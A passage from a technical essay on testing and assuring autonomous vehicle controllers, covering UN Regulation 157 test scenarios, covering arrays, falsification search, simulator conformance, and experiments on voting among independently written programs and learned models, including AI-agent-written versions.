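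The regulation also offers two models of a "competent and careful" human driver, which authorities can use to decide which collisions are preventable. The driver in the first model notices a cut-in when the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If the driver's car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before braking starts, by 2.9 metres while it builds up, and by 0.7 metres afterwards. To avoid a collision, the driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when they notice the cut-in.

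The driver in the second model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. At the same speeds, this driver plans to brake gently once the gap falls below about 42 metres, at 4 m/s² once it reaches 29 metres, and at the maximum of 6 m/s² once it falls below about 7 metres. The reaction time is again 0.75 seconds.

The formula is stricter than the first driver model for a fast cut-in and more lenient for a slow one. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other vehicle measures 1.9 metres across its tyres. If it moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the model's careful driver needs a gap of about 6 metres when the tester takes the measurement, but the formula requires a car to cope with anything above 4.5 metres. If the vehicle moves at half that speed, the driver has already begun to brake by the time of the measurement and needs a gap of only 2 metres. A car that only just meets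 the formula in a slow cut-in may still break the regulation's general rule against causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision.

Authorities must also include scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable, if there are any, because the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy when a crash is coming. They simulate a fault in at least one unit, but never in several at once. After the track tests, they drive the car on public roads in light and heavy traffic.

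The track rules do not specify how many times a car must pass each test. Even ten passes in ten runs with randomly chosen settings would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than 26% of such tests.

### A trillion combinations

The regulation lists many things that can vary in a scenario. For a cut-in, they could include the speeds of both vehicles, the gap and sideways distance between them, the other vehicle's sideways speed, braking and length, the road's width, slope and grip, the light, and the weather. Ten values for each of these 12 parameters give 10¹² combinations. A simulator that completed one run per second would need about 31,700 years to run them all, and a thousand such simulators would still need 32 years. Literally exhaustive testing is therefore impossible, even for one type of scenario.

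Testers can instead make sure that every pair of values from any two parameters occurs together at least once. Twelve parameters form 66 pairs, each with 100 combinations of values, so there are 6,600 combinations to cover. Since every run covers 66 of them, about a hundred runs might be enough. A set of runs that covers every combination is called a pairwise covering array.

One can be built with simple arithmetic. Give each parameter eleven values, numbered 0 to 10, because 11 is a prime number. For every choice of two numbers a and b between 0 and 10, do one run in which

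parameter i has the value a + i × b (for i = 0 to 10), and the twelfth parameter has the value b

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. If someone names two parameters and a value for each, exactly one choice of a and b produces both. That makes 11 × 11 = 121 runs. Wherever the unwanted eleventh value appears, the tester replaces it with any of the other ten. The whole set takes two minutes at one run per second.

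This array reliably finds a fault that depends on one or two of the chosen values, such as a failure on every icy downhill road, but it can miss a fault that requires three. If a car fails to see motorcycles when the sun is low and the road is wet, some run will include each pair of these conditions, but possibly none will include all three. For any three parameters, 121 runs cover at most 121 of the 1,000 combinations of their values. Adding a third number, c, to the construction covers every combination of three values in 1,331 runs, and covering every combination of four takes 14,641 runs.

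In the early 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that one or two conditions triggered most of the failures they examined in conventional software, and that no failure required more than six. There is less reason to expect this of neural networks, because they combine all their inputs in every layer, while conventional programs branch on a few variables at a time.

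Faults can also lie between the chosen values. Suppose a car reaches full braking 0.45 seconds after the measuring point in a cut-in, a tenth of a second too late for the UN formula. A tester tries closing speeds from 2 to 20 metres per second in steps of 2, each with times to collision from 0.5 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.5. The car passes all 100 tests, yet it breaks the rule at every one of those speeds, because the times to collision at which it wrongly collides always fall between two of the tester's values. At 10 metres per second, for example, they lie between 1.18 and 1.28 seconds. A pairwise array with these values would also miss the fault, although the fault involves only two parameters.

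### How much of a network the tests exercise

Testers of ordinary software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. If a program contains a rule for altitudes below 1,000 feet and no test goes that low, the coverage figure will be below 100%. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this measure fails for a neural network because every input exercises all the units to some degree. A single test can therefore give 100% coverage, even if the network's weights are random.

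Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 in an attempt to find a better measure. It counts a unit as covered if at least one test drives its output above a chosen threshold. The idea was that units no test has activated might hide untested behaviour, as unexecuted code does.

However, a unit's effect depends on which other units are on. A few encounters might achieve full neuron coverage of a VerticalCAS network by switching on each of its 125 ReLU units at least once, but they would test only a few of the network's on-off patterns. Almost all the patterns that occur in use could remain untested.

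Experiments also cast doubt on neuron coverage. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images to increase it, and found that as coverage rose, the tests detected fewer defects and the images became less natural. Zheng and colleagues similarly conclude that more neuron coverage does not necessarily improve fault detection. As an alternative, they mention measures of surprise, which compare a new input's effect on the network with the effects of familiar inputs.

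They prefer to measure coverage of the situations outside the network. Testers would list which kinds of road users, interactions and known hazards their scenarios include, and would test most heavily near the limits of what the system is meant to handle. A safety engineer can understand a gap in such a list, such as having no test with a cyclist overtaking on the right. But the list contains only what people thought of. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, still counts the lack of adequate coverage measures as a weakness of testing.

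### Searching for failures

Instead of fixing the tests in advance, a falsification program uses the result of each run to choose the next. It needs a score for how close a run came to breaking the specification, known as the robustness. If the specification forbids collisions, the score could be the smallest gap during the run, with a negative value for a collision. The program then works as follows:

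1. It describes the scenario with a limited set of numbers, such as the other driver's acceleration at ten moments.
2. It simulates one run and calculates the robustness.
3. It changes the numbers slightly and simulates again.
4. It keeps the change if the robustness fell. If the robustness rose by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.
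5. It stops when the robustness is negative, or when time runs out.

This version, called simulated annealing, accepts some changes that make the scenario less dangerous, which helps the search escape from a scenario that is more dangerous than its neighbours but still safe.

For the late-braking car, the smallest gap in metres is v × (TTC − v/12 − 0.45), where v is the closing speed in metres per second and TTC is the time to collision in seconds. At 10 metres per second, the gap is 17.2 metres for a time to collision of 3 seconds, 7.2 metres for 2 seconds and 2.2 metres for 1.5 seconds. Because the gap shrinks as the time gets shorter, the fourth run tries 1.25 seconds. The car collides, although the UN formula requires it to stop in time, so four runs have found a fault that 100 grid tests missed.

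Abbas and colleagues use the same search to test conformance. They run the model and the implementation on the same inputs and look for one that makes their outputs differ by more than τ and ε. They also repeat the search with different tolerances to estimate the tightest ones that hold. One of their examples is an engine's fuel controller in which the designers replaced look-up tables with polynomials to make a simpler model for analysis.

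A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Simulated annealing finds the worst case with a probability that approaches one as the search continues, but this guarantees little about an overnight search. The search also depends on robustness falling gradually as danger increases. If a camera network misses a motorcycle only in one kind of light, every nearby scenario may look safe.

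Plain falsification may also return absurd failures, such as a driver ahead who brakes at random ten times in a row. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to find the most likely failure instead, and applied it to ACAS X. At each step of a simulation, the program chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a movement by another vehicle. It tries to maximise

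Σ log p(x)

over all the steps of a run that ends in failure, where p(x) is the probability of the disturbance. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, if the disturbances are independent. For runs that end safely, the program deducts a penalty that grows with the distance by which they missed a failure. It learns from thousands of runs which choices lead to high totals, using reinforcement learning or a tree search like those in game-playing programs.

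Suppose the other car's acceleration follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Ignoring a constant, one jolt of 3 m/s² followed by two seconds of steady driving adds −4.5 to the total log-likelihood, while three jolts of 1 m/s² add −1.5. The second sequence is therefore e³, or about 20, times as likely. If both lead to a crash, adaptive stress testing scores the second higher. That sequence is more useful to a developer because it could happen in ordinary driving.

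A directed search can be far more efficient than random testing at finding failures, as Bak and Tran's work on ACAS Xu showed. But the number of failures it finds can't be read as a failure rate, because the search favors scenarios where failure is likely. Some of those failures may also be unavoidable for any driver. A careful-driver model like the UN's helps testers exclude them before judging the controller.

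### Training for the test

If developers know the tests, they can improve a car's results without making it much safer. They can run the official scenarios and adjust the network until it passes, while its behaviour in other situations stays the same or gets worse. This is easier with a learned controller than with ordinary software, because they only have to add the failed scenarios to the training data.

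In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which one side acts as the regulator and the other as the designer of a learned controller. The regulator writes safety rules, such as rules for lane keeping, acceleration and smooth turning, in a formal language for describing behaviour over time. It watches runs of the controller without access to its internal workings and gives each run a robustness score for each rule. The designer then changes the training rewards in response and retrains the controller. The researchers tested this on a controller for the racing game *Mario Kart*, using 100 runs on one unchanging track, and on a mobile robot, with six rules in all.

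After retraining, the share of runs that satisfied a rule rose by 43.8% on average, and total robustness improved for all six rules, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of them. The regulator evaluated the new controllers with the same rules that had guided the retraining, so the results do not show whether behaviour also improved in ways that no rule measured. In a test on a real TurtleBot3 robot, smooth driving improved by 27%.

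Sakano and colleagues think designers should have the rules during training, which is sensible because a regulator wants cars to learn to leave room for a vehicle that cuts in. Revealing the exact test runs is harmful, however, because a developer who knows that the test uses a gap of 12 metres can tune the car for that distance.

UN Regulation 157 makes it hard to tune a system to the tests. Its pass criteria are public and apply to any combination of settings within the system's limits, but the authority chooses the settings for the track tests and the route and time of day for the road tests. Choosing settings at random makes tuning even harder. If the late-braking car faces cut-ins with times to collision drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 5 seconds, it has an avoidable collision in 2% of them. The car passes all 100 tests on the fixed grid, but it would have only about a 9% chance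 of passing 121 new random tests.

Hidden tests lose their value with use, because a developer who learns why a car failed can train on that scenario. The authority then needs new tests. Keeping the settings secret also doesn't prevent a network from learning to recognise props that look the same at every test. The regulation's pedestrian tests use standard jointed dummies, which a network could learn to recognise more reliably than it recognises real people. For vehicles, the regulation allows ordinary production models, as well as robotic or soft targets that imitate vehicles with poor radar signatures.

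### From the simulator to the road

Most large batteries run in simulation, which is safe and lets a computer run many tests at once. A controller that passes in simulation may still fail on the road, because the simulated tyres may grip too well or the simulation may leave out dirt on the windscreen in front of the camera. Engineers usually respond by measuring the difference between simulation and reality. One way is to use conformance, where they stage the same scenario in the simulator and on a track and find the smallest τ and ε within which the two runs agree.

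They can then require a margin in simulation. Suppose the measured gap between the vehicles never differs from the simulated gap by more than ε = 0.4 metres, after allowing for a time shift of up to τ. If the smallest gap in a simulated run is 1.5 metres, the smallest gap in the corresponding real run is at least 1.1 metres. The time shift does not affect this result, because the simulated gap is at least 1.5 metres throughout the run. It would matter for a rule with a deadline, such as stopping within three seconds.

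Reachset conformance can help extend the closed-loop proofs, which hold only for the plant as modelled, to the real machine. If the model is reachset conformant with the machine, and engineers prove that every state in the model's reachable set is safe, then the machine is safe too. But they can establish conformance only for the runs they have measured. For other conditions, such as wet roads or worn tyres, they must take more measurements or assume that conformance still holds.

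Simulated cameras are harder to check than simulated tyres. Pixel similarity is a poor measure of a simulator's quality, because two images may differ in nearly every pixel and look the same to a person, while a change too small to see may alter a network's answer. Engineers can instead compare the car's behaviour, checking whether it brakes at the same moment for a simulated pedestrian as for a dummy on the track. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* goes further and allows two systems to conform even if they move quite differently, provided that they do similarly well against the specification for a task. This standard is easier to meet, but evidence about one task does not carry over to another.

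UN Regulation 157 allows simulation for scenarios that are hard to stage physically, but simulation may not replace the required physical tests. The manufacturer must state what the simulator covers, show that it is valid for the scenario, and compare its results with physical tests. The authority may check the simulator's accuracy against the track and road results. The UN's 2026 rules on driverless systems also combine virtual, track and road testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists frameworks for judging a simulator's credibility among the topics of the guidance accompanying those rules.

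Comparing a few dozen physical runs with their simulated counterparts can reveal that a simulator models braking very inaccurately. It is much less likely to reveal an error that matters only in rare scenarios, because developers cannot easily stage those on a track, which is also why they most need to simulate them.

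## Experiments with independently written programs that vote

Testing may miss a fault no matter how much is done, and voting is meant to keep a system safe when that happens. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed voting for software in 1978, under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write their own version of the same program without talking to one another.

The formula for two-out-of-three voting with independent failures adds the chances of the three ways in which exactly two versions can be wrong to the chance that all three are. With p as each version's failure probability, this gives

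3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, the system fails about three times in a million.

Independence would also overcome the limits of testing for very rare failures. If each flight hour counts as one trial, three voting programs that each fail less than once in 55,000 hours would together fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/r rule, running a hundred copies of a program for 69 days without a failure is enough to show that it fails less than once in 55,000 hours.

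### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate teams do not guarantee independent failures. Their model starts with all the programs that developers might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these programs that fail on it. Each team in effect draws one program at random, so two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

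P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is the figure for independent failures. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so versions fail together more often than independent ones would. Anyone who sees one version fail has learned that the input is probably a hard one, and should trust the other versions less.

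Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. Each version fails on one in ten of these and never fails on the rest, so it still fails once in 1,000 inputs. But the vote fails on hard inputs with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028. The system therefore fails on 2.8 of every 10,000 inputs, about 93 times as often as it would with independent failures. Voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of 3.6, compared with more than 300 if failures were independent.

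Adding versions helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. With independent failures, five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17.

Adding more versions can make failures more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote among three fails on it 65% of the time, and a vote among a very large number fails almost always. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number of versions is seven. They proved that voting helps on average as long as no input makes more than half of the programs fail. They had to invent their difficulty figures because hardly anyone had measured any.

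### Making the versions differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Inputs that are hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own difficulty function. For one version from each method,

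P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If, in the same example, each method has its own hard 1% of inputs and no input is hard for both, two versions written with different methods never fail together, whereas independent versions would do so once in a million inputs. A small overlap removes this advantage. If one in a hundred of A's hard inputs is also hard for B, the versions fail together once in a million inputs. If half of them are, the rate is 50 in a million, half the rate for two versions written with the same method.

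Developing programs by different methods can help a great deal without making their failures independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. Measuring this covariance takes many versions from each method, which no commercial project will have. A method may also differ from the others only in being worse, and the unreliability of its versions can then outweigh the benefit of variety.

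With two-out-of-three voting, writing the versions with different methods can make the system less safe, even if the methods are equally good. Suppose three rare inputs each occur once in 1,000. Method A always fails on inputs 1 and 2, method B on inputs 2 and 3, and method C on inputs 1 and 3. A version written with any of these methods fails twice in 1,000 inputs. But if the system uses one version from each method, two versions are wrong on every rare input, so the system fails three times in 1,000. Three versions written with method A would fail together only twice in 1,000. Littlewood and Miller found that a system that works as long as any one version does should spread its versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. They found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three voting.

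### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Some supporters of N-version programming hoped that developers could test each version less thoroughly and rely on voting to make up for it. One person suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. Both ideas depended on the versions failing independently, which no experiment had properly tested. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported such a test.

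Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and a list of settings. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each test required 241 true-or-false results, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

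Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a version in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million. They estimated that a million tests correspond to about 20 years of service if something unusual appears on the radar every ten minutes.

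The programs were mostly better than their programmers had guessed. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and even the worst failed on less than 1%. The average program failed on 702 tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126.

| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
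|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Versions written at different universities also failed on the same tests, so a shared university does not explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from California, failed on the same 323. If the two versions had failed independently, they would have failed together on less than one test on average.

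Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. Some were individual slips. One student typed y[i] instead of y[j] in one place, which caused 1,297 failures. Another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these tended to be subtler. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail on 231 tests and another fail on 37 of those same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons always agree in exact arithmetic, but they can differ in borderline cases when precision is limited.

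Knight and Leveson suggested that programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than misconceptions that programmers share, so the faults that remain are the shared ones. The specification probably did not cause these faults, since Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

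The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year, but experience did not obviously help. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis, who worked at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

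The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually, and that a strict development process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this happen with faults in apparently unrelated parts of their own programs. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates for its six programs nor a test of independence. After acceptance, it found another identical pair among only 11 further faults, which fits the idea that shared faults are the ones that survive testing.

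The students' programs were not bad by the standards of the time. Individually, they failed on 0.07% of their tests, while three-version systems in two earlier UCLA experiments had failed on 10% and 20%, although some of those earlier tests may have been unusually hard.

The best evidence against the critics comes from a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its development process was similar to the one used at UCLA, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. After 921,000 tests, the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

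Another objection was to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted a voted system as failed whenever a majority of its versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. Mark Joseph, another of Avizienis's former students, argued that such a system gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has failed too. I think whether that counts as failure depends on the machine, since a railway can stop its trains when the computers disagree but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The definition made no difference in this experiment, because a recount that voted separately on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome.

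The critics also thought the problem was too small to leave room for variety. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less freedom. A voter that compares intermediate results can catch errors early, but all the versions must then calculate the same intermediate results, which makes them more alike.

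The critics were right that one experiment with students cannot show how well careful industrial teams would do. But they offered no measurements to support the claim that programs fail independently, and it is still a conjecture that a better process would make them do so.

### Better than one version, worse than independence

Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although many people, especially in the United States, took the experiment as a reason not to use voting at all. The average single version failed about 700 times in a million tests, and the average three-version system failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version average would have been about one. In the NASA experiment, the averages were 6,000 failures per million for single versions and 200 for three-version systems.

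Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they knew of. But some of Knight and Leveson's three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and no system could improve on the six programs that never failed. Littlewood and colleagues see voting partly as insurance, because a developer who writes a single version cannot know in advance whether it will be one of the bad ones.

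It is less clear whether writing additional versions is worth the cost. In a 1985 experiment with professional programmers, a second version took over whenever a check rejected the first version's output, masking about 70% of failures. Spending the same money on improving one version might work as well, although each further improvement tends to cost more than the last.

Identical programs can also provide some protection if they run slightly out of step. In Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, pairs of identical programs survived 82% of the failures caused by software. Many faults take effect only when a program's memory is in a particular state, and the two copies were in different states.

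Somebody still has to measure how often the combined system fails, because a manufacturer cannot simply multiply the versions' failure rates. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not necessarily fail together once in a million.

### Programs written by AI agents

Hiring several teams is expensive, but an AI coding agent can write another version cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 23 language models, asking each for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. They gave the models the original specification and, as in the original experiment, required each version to pass 200 acceptance tests. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed.

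| Result on a million tests | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs without a failure | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures, single program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

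The agents' programs were better individually, but voting helped them less. Voting cut mean failures by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs and three for the agents'. If the agents' versions had failed independently, the average three-version system would have had less than one failure in a million tests.

One very bad version accounts for much of even this threefold reduction. Its 10,469 failures add 218 to the mean for single versions, but in a three-version system the other two can usually outvote it. Without it, the mean would be 173 for single versions and about 136 for three-version systems, a reduction of only a fifth.

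Nearly all the failures that voting does not correct come from one shared mistake. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 tests. Any three-version system with at least two of these 18 programs would also fail on all 419, and 5,406 of the 17,296 possible systems include at least two.

The mistake was in the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is much smaller if the points lie almost on a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (5, 0.1) and (10, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all of them has a radius of about 125. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. OpenAI's Codex was the exception, and none of its 11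 accepted programs failed any test.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. They show that an ambiguity in how to compare angles caused errors in a few programs. But whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, so the main fault looks like a mistake in geometry, much like the students' mistakes in 1986. They also conclude that voting among agents' programs is useful. The benefit was modest, with no failures in 68% of the three-version systems, compared with 56% of the single programs.

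Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more problems. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and had groups of the remaining programs vote. A group succeeded if its majority passed every test for the problem.

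Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. If the versions had failed independently, reliability with five would have been roughly 0.95. Voting achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have produced with three versions, and 44% with five.

Using different models helped most. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain with three versions and 24% with five. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for different methods, but even the least similar pair of models failed together more often than chance would explain.

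The best single model, GPT-OSS, also beat every mixture. It reached 0.98 alone, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A developer who knows which model is best may therefore do better to use it alone.

Programs that fail on different tests can still share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for a problem about how values are arranged on a grid. The programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored the arrangement. Their failures were also more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where a backup is most useful.

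These figures may not apply to the best current models, because the study left out the largest ones, partly to save money. Nogueira and colleagues also chose problems of medium difficulty, on which programs fail often enough to compare. They calculated the possible gain as if all tests of a problem were equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from tests that are harder than others. The shortfall still matters to users, because hard inputs also occur in service.

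Shared models could also undermine the rules for independent checking. These rules usually require the checker to have separate staff, management and funding from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two companies can meet these conditions and still miss the same faults if both rely on the same AI model. Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly, by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the developer's own faults by the rate at which it misses faults that someone else planted. A ratio of one would indicate independence. This is so far only a proposal, and the paper reports no measurements of its own.

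### Two programs on an Airbus

Airliners already use separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed. According to Knight and Leveson, each program runs on its own microprocessor, the two do not run in step, and the system continuously compares their outputs. It disconnects itself if the outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time.

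The programs differ so that a mistake in one is less likely to be in the other. Comparing two programs does not reveal which one is wrong, so the system shuts down when they disagree, and backup procedures let the crew continue the flight and land safely without it. A dangerous output can get through only if both programs are wrong in nearly the same way. However, shutdowns are more frequent, since a failure of either program is enough to cause one. Swedish State Railways used the same principle for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if two programs disagreed.

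Airbus went further with the A320, A330 and A340, which depend on software for the flight controls themselves. It again used different programs, and for the A320 it deliberately varied how the teams developed them. It also used different types of processor, since processors can have design faults too. Littlewood and colleagues note that the different programs only provided additional confidence and were not the basis for approving these aircraft.

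Boeing used different processors in its 777 but decided against independently written programs. Keeping the software teams apart would have required restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication is an important way of finding mistakes in the requirements. This is a good reason, because every version implements the same requirements and voting cannot correct a mistake in them.

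The service record does not show which company was right. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a design fault in software that used different versions. The versions had sometimes disagreed in service, but this may happen because of a temporary hardware fault or a harmless difference between two correct programs. Rushby observed that, by 2011, nobody had attributed a passenger crash to a software error, which applies to both Boeing's and Airbus's aircraft.

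## Experiments with several learned models that vote

Developers can make another version of a learned controller by training it again with something changed. This requires more computing time but no second team of programmers. How much the versions' errors differ depends on what the developers change.

| What developers change | Example | What the versions still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Different starting weights | Architecture, data, labels and sensors |
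| Architecture or algorithm | More layers, or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | Data, labels and sensors |
| Training data | Photographs from different cities | Labelling rules and usually the type of camera |
| Input | The same image shifted by two pixels | The network itself |
| Sensor | Radar instead of a camera | The scene |

Every version also has the same specification, so three networks trained on the VerticalCAS table will all learn any bad advice in it. Developers often start from the same public datasets too, and every network trained on such a dataset learns the same mistake from a wrong label.

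Giving each version its own data would reduce this overlap, but each network would learn from fewer examples. Machida notes in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019) that in practice developers use all their data to build the best single model.

Changing the kind of model seems to reduce correlated errors more than changing its size. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared image classifiers trained on small samples. The errors of two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were closely correlated, but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. In a second test, eight models predicted Californian house prices, each without one of the inputs. Their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, probably because the inputs they shared were enough to determine most predictions.

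### Digits and traffic signs

Machida trained three models on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on another 10,000. The neural network made 109 errors, a random forest 293, and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, 296. For 43 of the 109 digits that the network misclassified, at least one of the other two models was right. The drawback was that all three models agreed on the right answer for only 95.61% of the digits, whereas the network alone was right on 98.91%.

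A majority vote was right on 98.07% of the digits, which was worse than the network alone. Machida's counts imply that the vote corrected 20 of the network's errors but got 104 other digits wrong because both other models were wrong where the network was right. By the same arithmetic, voting beats the best model only if that model is the only one wrong more often than it is the only one right.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested three neural networks on 6,315 photographs of German traffic signs. The table compares their results with Machida's. Machida calculated the independence figure in the first row, and the other figures follow from the published error rates.

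| Test | Versions | Errors, best version | Errors, majority vote | Errors, vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Neural network, random forest, support vector machine | 1.09% | 1.93% | 0.15% |
| Digits | Three neural networks | 0.89% | 0.90% | 0.04% |
| Belgian traffic signs | Neural network, random forest, support vector machine | 5.2% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| German traffic signs | Three neural networks | 1.84% | 2.11% | 0.30% |

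In all four tests the vote did better than the average version but no better than the best one, and it failed between 3 and 22 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues defended voting as insurance against choosing a bad version. That argument is weaker here, because developers with thousands of labelled images can usually identify the best version. It still has some force if the system will operate in new conditions, where a different version may be best.

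Gao and colleagues also tried a more elaborate vote. Each network gives every possible sign c a probability gᵢ(c), and the system chooses the sign with the highest value of

Σ wᵢ × gᵢ(c)

where wᵢ is the weight of network i. They calculated the weights from a separate set of images, on which a dangerous mistake (such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit) counted ten times as much as a minor one. The best network made 17 dangerous mistakes and the weighted vote made 11. When they divided the images differently, the numbers were 16 and 14, so the benefit may be small.

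### Inputs designed to deceive

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network fail. The simplest method calculates how each pixel affects the network's error L and moves every pixel a small distance ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, repeats this in smaller steps.

Gao and colleagues used both attacks on their traffic signs. With ε = 0.03, the simple attack reduced the accuracy of the weighted vote only from 98.35% to 98.15%. The stronger attack reduced it to 62%, which was still better than the 47% to 57% that the three networks scored individually.

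The comparison may also make the vote look better than it is. On unaltered signs, a simpler weighted vote gave the same results as the best network, which would happen if that network held more than half the total weight. Under the stronger attack, this weighted vote made 62 dangerous mistakes and the network made 118, which suggests that they were tested on different altered images.

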